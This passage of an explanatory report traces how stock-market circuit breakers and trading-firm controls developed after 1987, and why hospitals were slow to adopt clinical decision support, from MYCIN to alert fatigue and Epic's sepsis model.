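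This was a good reply to people who compared a halt with a market that stayed open, because the real alternative in October 1987 was a market that failed piece by piece. But the reply only works for a fall large enough to overwhelm the market's systems. A halt after a modest fall interrupts a market that would have kept working, so the case for circuit breakers depends heavily on where the threshold is.

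The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was not at first persuaded of the need for automatic halts. In March 1988 its chairman, David Ruder, told Congress that a limit might be too high to help or so low that it caused needless disruption. Traders might also panic as the market neared a limit, and hurry to sell before it closed. According to *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988), the SEC preferred to judge each crisis on actual market conditions. It also opposed price limits on individual stocks, because they could prevent investors from selling when they most needed to.

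Two months after the Brady report, the exchanges were still making decisions without considering the effect on related markets, according to WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*. The board of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which supervised the over-the-counter market, voted "overwhelmingly" against supporting circuit breakers in March and again in May.

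Officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator proposed a compromise in May. All American stock, options and futures markets would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. At the time those were falls of about 12 and 20 percent. The SEC supported the plan, and Ruder now described circuit breakers as a way to "calm the fear and panic". The proposal was also different, since these halts had a fixed length and the rule the SEC rejected in March would have closed the market for the day.

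The agencies also had a political reason to agree. The Brady panel had recommended putting one agency in charge of issues that crossed markets, and had suggested the Federal Reserve. Several bills in Congress would also have changed the regulatory structure. George Gould, the Treasury official who presented the group's work to Congress in June, said that voluntary cooperation would largely achieve what those bills intended. He added that the group's existence had kept pressure on the exchanges to make reforms themselves. According to *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould* (1988), the aim was to replace unplanned halts with planned ones without making halts more frequent. Gould said that narrow limits that often shut the market would be self-defeating.

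In July the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, often rivals, jointly proposed a one-year trial of the 250-point and 400-point halts. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* reported that some critics found the plan too weak and others thought halts would do harm. The president of the brokerage Shearson Lehman Hutton thought halting after 250 points meant waiting until the market had broken before trying to fix it. Robert Kirby, who had served on the Brady panel, called that threshold "tokenism". Other critics said halts would frighten investors and orders would pile up, making it hard to find a fair price at which to reopen.

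Jack Barbanel, a futures trader, pointed out that prices had fallen even faster after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Hong Kong Stock Exchange reopened in October 1987. This was weak evidence against the new plan for automatic halts, because Hong Kong had closed for a week while other markets were falling, and its prices still had to adjust to the bad news. A spokeswoman for the New York exchange replied that under the plan, investors would know when trading would resume, which should help calm them.

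The exchanges adopted the halts in October 1988. The dealers' association also began halting its market whenever New York's circuit breakers stopped trading. Opponents could accept the rule more easily because it was adopted on a trial basis and because, with thresholds of 12 and 20 percent, it would almost never halt trading.

### Why one exchange cannot sensibly halt alone

Shares, index futures and options on the same companies are close substitutes. An investor who wants to reduce risk when the futures market is closed can sell shares instead, with nearly the same effect. A halt in one market therefore moves some of the selling to another, which may already be under strain.

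A sharp fall on Friday, October 13, 1989, gave some evidence of this. A buyout of United Airlines' parent company had collapsed, and at 2:07 p.m. Chicago time the S&P 500 future reached a 12-point limit and stopped trading. That limit was equivalent to about 90 points in the Dow, so the New York exchange was still far from its own 250-point halt. In the half hour from 2:00, New York's volume rose to 45.9 million shares, against an average of 12.6 million per half hour earlier in the day. The futures market reopened at 2:30 but hit another limit 15 minutes later. In the last half hour of trading, New York's volume was about five times its earlier average.

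The bad news would have increased trading anyway. But when the futures market officially closed, sell orders worth about $330 million were still unfilled, which suggests that many sellers had been unable to trade in Chicago. Moser thinks some of this selling moved to New York. The halt also failed to keep prices in the two markets together, one of its stated purposes.

Different limits can also cause trouble for clearinghouses. From April 1998, for example, the Chicago exchange capped a day's fall in its future at 20 percent, while New York allowed shares to fall 30 percent. Suppose a trader has an options position that loses $3 million when the market falls 30 percent, and has hedged it with futures. The futures should gain $3 million, but at the capped price they gain only $2 million. The trader has to find the other $1 million in cash that day, when borrowing is hardest, even though the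 hedge was sound. The Chicago Fed warned that many traders seeking credit for this reason could strain the whole system.

An exchange also has a commercial reason not to halt first, since it loses trading fees while its competitors stay open. Because of these problems, exchanges would accept automatic halts only if they were coordinated, a condition that did not apply to, say, a hospital choosing its own software. The closest comparison is with railways that run over each other's track. Today the stock and futures markets halt together when the S&P 500 falls far enough, according to *S&P 500 Price Limits*, a guide from CME Group, the Chicago exchange's parent company.

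### A threshold that drifted

The exchanges had set the thresholds in points, and share prices then rose so much that by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. The 1988 working group had expected to review the levels every quarter to keep them near 12 and 20 percent, but the exchanges left them alone for more than eight years. The halts had never been triggered in that time, so nobody had suffered from the neglect. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported in 1996 that the SEC was urging the exchanges to raise the thresholds, and in early 1997 they raised them to 350 and 550 points.

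| In force from | Falls that halt trading | Size when introduced | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow | about 12% and 19% | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | 4.5% and 7% | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| Early 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | the same | up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
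| April 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | the same | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

The market-wide halt was first triggered on October 27, 1997, during a financial crisis in Asia. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down 350 points, or only 4.54 percent. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt, so the market closed 30 minutes early. The next day it rose 4.7 percent on record volume.

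The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), the same group of agencies that had proposed the halts, found that the first halt was unnecessary. The market had become much better at handling large volumes since 1987, and trading systems were coping. Brokers were not short of cash, and most traders waited for the half hour to end. Half of the S&P 500 shares on the New York exchange were trading again within two minutes of the reopening, faster than on an ordinary morning.

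In January 1998 Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that thresholds of 10 and 20 percent would have stopped trading in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. He also said the SEC would consider regulatory measures if the New York exchange did not approve substantial increases in its thresholds at its next board meeting (*Testimony of Arthur Levitt*, 1998). Regulators who had asked for automatic halts ten years earlier were now pressing the exchanges to halt trading less often. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in April and agreed to recalculate the point values every quarter. They also stopped applying the 10 percent halt after 2:30 p.m. so that it would not close the market early.

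Smaller automatic restrictions had become much more intrusive. The New York exchange's "collar" restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points. It took effect about 310 times in 1997, compared with about 130 times in the six years from 1990 to 1995. Another rule diverted large computerized orders into a separate file for five minutes, in case they were badly out of balance. The exchange used it 37 times in 1997, but the diverted orders had never been unbalanced enough to justify halting a stock. These rules survived partly because each use was only a small nuisance.

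### Do traders race the halt?

Ruder worried in 1988 that a limit might speed up selling, which is now called the magnet effect. It is hard to measure because prices about to reach a limit are usually falling fast already. A researcher has to show that they fell faster than they would have without the limit.

The two halts of October 1997 gave different results. The Dow came within seven points of the first threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which suggests the threshold was not pulling prices down. Volume did not jump before the halt either. After the reopening, however, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent in the hour and a half before the first halt. The effective spread, a measure of what it costs to trade immediately, also rose from 12.9 to 18.1 cents a share.

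The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) reports that nearly all of the most active trading firms interviewed by SEC staff said the second threshold had exerted a strong pull. But the firms could not tell whether traders feared the halt itself or losing the last half hour of trading. Some firms that traded by computer model said they had not sold any faster, because their models did not account for circuit breakers and the firms could not rewrite them in an afternoon. Prices also fell unevenly from minute to minute, and the fall slowed just before the second threshold. The evidence is consistent with a magnet effect but does not prove one.

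Markets with daily price limits on every stock provide many more cases. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move no more than 7 percent a day. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated toward the lower one. So the effect is probably real in some markets, though this study gives less support for the rush to sell that worried regulators most.

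In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, then reached 7 percent within minutes of reopening. On January 7 it hit both limits again, and the market closed after about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that it had produced a magnet effect.

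The Chinese thresholds were almost the same as the falls of about 4.5 and 7 percent that had paused and then closed the New York market in 1997. American regulators had judged those levels far too low, and Chinese share prices were more volatile. Because a further fall of only two percentage points would end the day's trading, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so immediately after the pause. Prices also fell because investors were worried about China's currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and prices kept falling that month after the regulator had removed the circuit breaker. The episode is good evidence against that design but weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general.

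### Halts for single stocks

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in the flash crash. At its lowest, the Dow was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a cent because nearly everyone who normally offered to buy them had withdrawn. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading, because the fall had not reached 10 percent and the worst of it came after 2:30 p.m., when the 10 percent halt no longer applied. Changes made after the unneeded halt of 1997 had allowed a dangerous fall like this to happen without a halt.

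One automatic halt did work that afternoon. The Chicago exchange's system paused trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to rise. The exchange acted alone, but its success doesn't show that coordination is unnecessary. Five seconds gave sellers very little time to move their orders elsewhere, and many individual shares went on falling in New York even after the future had recovered.

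Five weeks later the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual stocks, an idea it had rejected in 1988. At first, trading in an S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes on every exchange if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 percent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band can therefore block a single mistaken trade while other trading in the stock continues.

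The new system also paused trading unnecessarily. When the market opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, the system triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this while trading in either was paused, so the coordination problem of 1989 recurred within a single market.

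The market-wide halt, now triggered by a 7 percent fall, took effect four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On three of those days prices closed below their level at the halt, but halts are meant to keep the market working, and the exchanges reopened on schedule each time. An industry working group studied the halts and concluded that they had calmed trading without doing harm. The exchanges had an interest in that conclusion, but the breakdowns of 1987 did not recur, which supports it. The group could learn little about the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

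The thresholds have not changed since 2013. On April 4, 2025, the S&P 500 fell 6 percent after the United States announced large tariffs, but there was no market-wide halt. A fall that size would have stopped the market in 1997. The Chicago exchange uses matching limits for its S&P 500 futures during the day and a 7 percent limit overnight, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also briefly pauses trading after a move of 3.5 percent within an hour.

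### Controls inside trading firms

A circuit breaker responds to prices and cannot detect whether an order is a mistake. The firm sending the order is better able to check, but checking takes time, and high-speed traders compete over tiny fractions of a second. Before 2010, some brokers let these traders send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no automatic checks.

The SEC ended that practice in November 2010 with its market access rule. Brokers must have automatic controls designed to block orders before they reach the market if the orders are mistaken or would take a customer or the firm past a set financial limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule requires what this report calls enforcing mode for the other technologies, since an on-screen warning does not block an order.

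Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, showed on August 1, 2012, what could happen without such a block. The firm was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on, so orders with the signal made the eighth server run the old code. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed shares, so the server kept sending pieces of an order to exchanges after the order was complete.

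Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, senior employees could see a huge position building up on the firm's risk monitor, but the monitor was not connected to the system that sent orders. It gave no automatic alerts, so it relied on people watching it, and they had to remember the limits because it did not display them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit,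 but nothing enforced it.

One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that stopped automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm therefore knew how to build such a control but had left it off the router, even though the market access rule was in force. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given every other broker a much stronger reason to check its own systems.

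Ten years later, controls at Citigroup's London trading business stopped only part of a mistaken order. On May 2, 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

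The trader had dismissed a warning, much as doctors often dismiss drug alerts. The pop-up contained 711 messages but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could close it without scrolling through the rest. Citigroup had no control that would reject the whole basket as absurd. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another fine of £33.9 million, partly for breaking rules on algorithmic trading. Unlike Knight's faulty router, the algorithm traded slowly, which probably prevented a much larger loss. It had sold less than 1 percent of the order by the time the trader noticed.

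## Why did doctors and hospitals leave decision support unused, and what made it common?

In the 1970s, researchers in California and the north of England built programs that diagnosed or prescribed about as well as specialists, but hardly any hospitals used them. By 2015, three-quarters of American hospitals had electronic records, which the federal government had subsidized and which usually included automatic drug warnings. Doctors dismissed most of the warnings. The price of the software mattered less than the price of train protection did for the railways. Decision support took up doctors' time, and much of its advice wasn't worth the interruption.

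### Programs that matched specialists

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN to choose antibiotics for serious infections. It used if-then rules based on the judgment of infectious disease specialists. A doctor typed answers to questions about a patient, and the program listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs and doses.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which nobody had yet identified the cause. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same written summaries the program received. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually been given, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers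 was a computer.

The evaluators accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN's drugs always covered the organism responsible if it was treatable, while two of the specialists missed one each. But MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 2 ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal with one another. In one case, four rejected MYCIN's penicillin because they would have added a second drug, while the other four had chosen penicillin alone.

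Stanford's researchers planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978, according to their *Major Lessons from This Work*. The program ran on a shared research computer, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. No hospital could have bought it. MYCIN was never available by the test used for the railways, so nobody refused it, although people often cite it as the classic case of doctors rejecting a computer.

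The program from Leeds got much further. Tim de Dombal, a surgeon, wanted to help junior doctors decide which patients with sudden abdominal pain needed an operation. The program calculated from earlier patients' records how common each symptom was in each disease, then combined the symptoms using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the odds that a new patient has appendicitis rather than harmless pain start at 1 to 2. If the patient has a symptom that is three times as common in appendicitis as in harmless pain, the odds become 3 to 2. A second symptom that is four times as common raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. This calculation assumes the symptoms occur independently within each disease, which is only roughly true.

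In *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), de Dombal and colleagues reported that a computer program correctly diagnosed 91.8 percent of 304 cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. In a trial of 16,737 patients at eight hospitals, published in 1986, doctors' initial diagnoses were right 45.6 percent of the time before they had the program and 65.3 percent with it. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent.

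These are large gains, but along with the computer the hospitals had introduced regular feedback to doctors and a structured form for recording symptoms. Later research suggested that the form accounted for much of the improvement. A hospital that adopted the form but not the computer may therefore have made a sensible choice.

### Why the early programs did not spread

The best-documented reason is the work of entering data. Both programs needed a doctor or an assistant to enter facts that were already on paper, and a doctor treating a very sick patient had little time for that. Wards also had no computers. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* (2024) attributes MYCIN's failure to reach clinical practice to both problems and to ethical concerns. The ethical concerns are harder to assess because MYCIN never got far enough for a hospital to reject it over them.

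Doctors elsewhere also had reason to doubt results from one site. The Leeds program relied on how often diseases and symptoms occurred in Leeds, and it was noticeably less accurate when surgeons in Copenhagen tried it on Danish patients. The 1986 trial largely answered this objection within Britain, but the program still did not become routine there, so weak evidence cannot fully explain why doctors left it unused.

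It was unclear whether a doctor could be held liable for following bad advice from a program or for ignoring good advice, as there were few court decisions on the subject. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the unsettled questions, along with cost, acceptability to doctors and the effect on patients. This uncertainty probably made hospitals cautious, but there is little direct evidence that it stopped any particular hospital from using decision support.

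Doctors also cared about their authority. In a survey by members of the Stanford group, physicians generally welcomed computers that would help them and opposed ones that would make their decisions for them. They cared more about whether a program could explain its advice than about whether it was always right. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Khairat, Marc and colleagues, 2018) still listed fear of losing autonomy among the obstacles, but most complaints in the studies it reviewed were practical. Doctors said the software interrupted their work, raised too many alerts and gave advice of doubtful validity.

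### Reminders that lasted

Clement McDonald, a physician in Indianapolis, built a much more modest system. His clinic already kept part of its records on a computer. Before each appointment, the computer checked the patient's data against several hundred simple rules and printed any reminders for the doctor, such as that a patient on a certain drug needed a blood test nobody had ordered. The doctor didn't have to type anything and could ignore the reminders without penalty.

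McDonald described the trial in *Protocol-based Computer Reminders, the Quality of Care and the Non-perfectibility of Man* (1976). Nine doctors worked part of the time with reminders and part without. With reminders, they acted on 51 percent of the events that called for a response, compared with 22 percent without. McDonald concluded that most of the lapses came from the limits of human attention rather than ignorance. Reminders of this kind stayed in use in Indianapolis for decades, and the alerts in today's medical records developed from them.

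A hospital in Salt Lake City later succeeded with a program that, like MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. It took laboratory results, allergies and kidney function straight from the hospital's computer records and suggested a drug and dose. *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents* (Evans and colleagues, 1998) compared 545 intensive care patients treated with the program and 1,136 treated earlier. Orders for drugs to which patients had recorded allergies fell from 146 (about 13 per 100 patients) to 35 (about 6 per 100). Other care may have improved in the meantime, so the program may not account for the whole drop. Doctors did use the program, which spared them work that MYCIN would have added.

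### How an alert works

Most alerts today depend on computerized order entry, in which a doctor chooses drugs and tests on a screen instead of writing them down. *On the alert*, an account of a European workshop, explains that the software combines a database of medical knowledge with algorithms that run while the doctor is prescribing.

A doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and can cause dangerous bleeding. When the doctor selects the antibiotic, the system converts the choice into a code and retrieves the codes for the patient's other drugs. It then looks up each pair in a table of known interactions, where this pair has a high severity grade. If the grade is above a level set by the hospital, the system shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the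 order, change it or continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. An allergy check works the same way, using the patient's recorded allergies. A dose check also needs arithmetic, such as estimating kidney function from a blood test and the patient's age.

The rule can use only coded data in the record. It will warn about a recorded allergy that was really an upset stomach, and about two drugs the patient has taken together safely for years. A doctor who has already arranged extra blood tests because of an interaction will often see the same warning as one who has never heard of it.

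Order entry also changed who dealt with these problems. In the hospital described in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*, nurses used to fax handwritten orders from the intensive care unit to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist screened them and consulted the doctor if necessary. After the hospital adopted order entry, warnings about drug interactions, doses and allergies appeared on the doctor's screen during prescribing. This catches mistakes earlier, but the doctor now also sees trivial warnings that a pharmacist would have dismissed.

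### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

In late 2002 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large hospital in Los Angeles, began requiring its doctors to enter orders in a system it had built at a reported cost of $34 million. Doctors complained that entering an order now took minutes instead of seconds on paper, and that the system interrupted them with warnings and rejected misspelled drug names. After about three months, several hundred of them demanded that the hospital stop, and in January 2003 it suspended the system and went back to paper.

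Most of these doctors were in private practice and could have taken their patients to another hospital, so management could not simply order them to keep using the system. Train drivers who disliked automatic braking had no such power. The revolt is also poor evidence of what doctors thought of automated safety checks, because they rejected the whole ordering system, which included the checks.

Evidence from another hospital suggests that doctors also had reason to worry about patient safety. Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial ordering system in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied 1,942 children who were transferred there from other hospitals. Their death rate rose from 2.8 percent before the change to 6.6 percent after it.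 Staff could no longer enter orders before a child arrived, and nurses had to leave the bedside to use a computer. A children's hospital in Seattle later installed the same product with more preparation and saw no significant rise in deaths. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the system caused the additional deaths in Pittsburgh, but it shows why a doctor might reasonably resist a rushed installation.

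Physicians at five community hospitals had also feared that order entry would add to their work, according to *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*. Once the systems were running, nobody the researchers interviewed wanted to return to paper. Local champions had presented the change as a matter of patient safety and played down the savings. All five hospitals had completed their installations, so we can learn little from them about hospitals that gave up. As late as 2010, Kazemi, Fors and colleagues wrote in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* that only a minority of hospitals had succeeded with order entry, and named physicians' resistance as one of the main barriers.

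### A machine that sedated patients

Unlike decision support, which leaves the final action to a doctor, Sedasys acted by itself. This machine, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave healthy adults the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations and monitored their breathing, blood oxygen and heart. It periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded too slowly or the oxygen level fell, it reduced or stopped the drug.

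The US Food and Drug Administration rejected Sedasys in 2010, although an expert panel had voted for it, and then approved it in 2013. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine. Using it cost around $150 per examination, while an anesthesiologist could cost more than ten times as much. But the approval limited it to healthy patients and to places where an anesthesia professional was immediately available, which removed part of the saving. Only a handful of hospitals bought it, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales.

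Anesthesiologists' desire to protect their income probably played a part in the rejection of the Sedasys sedation machine. But insurers often paid separately for an anesthesiologist, so the clinic that bought the machine might not have saved money. Some doctors also wanted deeper sedation than Sedasys would give. Safety is a weaker explanation, since in the main trial of about 1,000 patients, those sedated by the machine had fewer and shorter drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual drugs by hand. However, that trial did not compare the machine with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the service it threatened to replace.

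### The government pays for records

In 2008 fewer than 10 percent of American hospitals had electronic health records and only 17 percent had computerized drug ordering, according to *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020). By 2015, 75 percent had at least a basic electronic record. Kwan and colleagues attribute the rapid change to the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009.

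Under the Act, a doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and a hospital could receive millions. In 2015, Medicare began reducing its payments to doctors and hospitals that had not complied. To qualify in the first stage, a hospital had to enter drug orders electronically for some of its patients, switch on checks for allergies and drug interactions, and run at least one other decision support rule. Hospitals therefore adopted the alerts along with the other requirements, whether or not their doctors wanted them.

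Electronic records might have spread without the payments as computers became cheaper. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) tested this in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* by comparing hospitals that were eligible for the payments with those that were not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterward. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap is wide enough to make the payments the most likely cause of most of the growth. The payments rewarded hospitals for having the alerts on, but doctors could still dismiss them.

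### Installed but ignored

Doctors were already overriding most drug alerts before HITECH. In *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (2003), Weingart and colleagues found that physicians at five practices had overridden 91 percent of allergy alerts and 89 percent of alerts for serious drug interactions. Reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts they examined to be inappropriate, and few patients came to harm after an override. The researchers concluded that the threshold for alerting was too low.

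Later studies found a wider range of override rates, from a little under half of alerts to nearly all, depending on the system and the type of alert. The override rate alone is weak evidence of whether the doctors were wrong. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, counted 157,483 alerts over three years and found that doctors overrode 53 percent. The researchers then checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts.

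| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors dismissed allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, though they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney ones. This is good evidence of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reading alerts after seeing too many useless ones, because doctors who weighed each alert on its merits would not have treated the two types alike. Turning off most of the allergy alerts might well have protected patients better than adding new alerts.

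Hospitals have been slow to cut trivial drug interaction warnings, partly because it is easier to blame someone for a missing warning than for too many. If a supplier leaves an interaction out of its database and a patient dies, a lawyer can point to the omission. Doctors lose only a few seconds to each trivial warning, even when there are thousands of them.

A hospital can also have its software block dangerous orders instead of only warning about them. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this with the warfarin interaction in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Their system blocked the order unless the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or the doctor got permission from a pharmacist. Doctors abandoned the dangerous combination after 57 percent of the blocks, compared with 14 percent of cases in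 a control group that got the usual procedure. But the block harmed four patients by delaying a drug they needed, in cases the rule's designers had not foreseen, and the ethics board stopped the trial early.

Across all kinds of decision support, the benefits are modest. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. In a typical control group, 39.4 percent of patients received the care the software recommended. Decision support raised that share by an average of 5.8 percentage points, to less than half. Thirty trials reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a healthy blood pressure, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

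Results varied widely around these averages. Care improved by 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and by 62 in one. Systems that made doctors record a reason for declining the advice did better by 4.8 points, and systems that let them carry out the recommendation directly did better by 4.4, but neither feature explained much of the variation. Kwan and colleagues found no link between larger effects and the mature systems that some hospitals had built themselves. That gives little support to an editorial published with the study, which partly blamed the commercial record platforms, according to SPS, a medicines service of Britain's National Health Service. Only 17 of the 122 trials had taken alert fatigue into account.

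In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) put average uptake of these systems at 34.2 percent. Only 12.4 percent of the studies that otherwise qualified for their review had measured uptake, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist.

### A sepsis alarm and its maker's figures

Hospitals have also accepted decision support too readily. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, kills many hospital patients, but early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, although Epic had tested it at only three sites.

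Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled outside tests at 11 sites and got 0.65. In one of those tests, at the University of Michigan, the model caught a third of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold, and 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. One likely problem was that the model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

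Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. In Epic's own tests, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time Epic's figures held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the tests excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a routine blood count was available, who made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

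Even the better model produces many false alarms, because only 2 to 7 percent of the patients had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The model also recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts about a patient for a while after the first. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

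By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations were still running the original. Some may have had local results that justified keeping it, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### Recent studies of use and accuracy

Whether clinicians accept decision support depends partly on how long they have had it. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted the findings of 67 hospital studies by time since installation. Poor design and a bad fit with daily work were problems at every stage. In the first six months, clinicians also complained that they could not see how the software reached its advice and that they lacked instructions for using it. Doubts about the accuracy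 of the underlying data mostly appeared later, once people knew the system better. After two to five years, clinicians often combined the advice with their own judgment and rejected it when the two conflicted. Studies of systems in use for more than five years described ways of working around the software's faults.

The pattern is plausible but not firmly established, because the review compared different systems at different ages rather than following the same ones over time. Only six of the studies covered the period from two to five years. No findings from after the second year concerned how hospitals managed the software, such as by collecting complaints and fixing their causes. Hospitals may be treating the work as finished once the software is installed.

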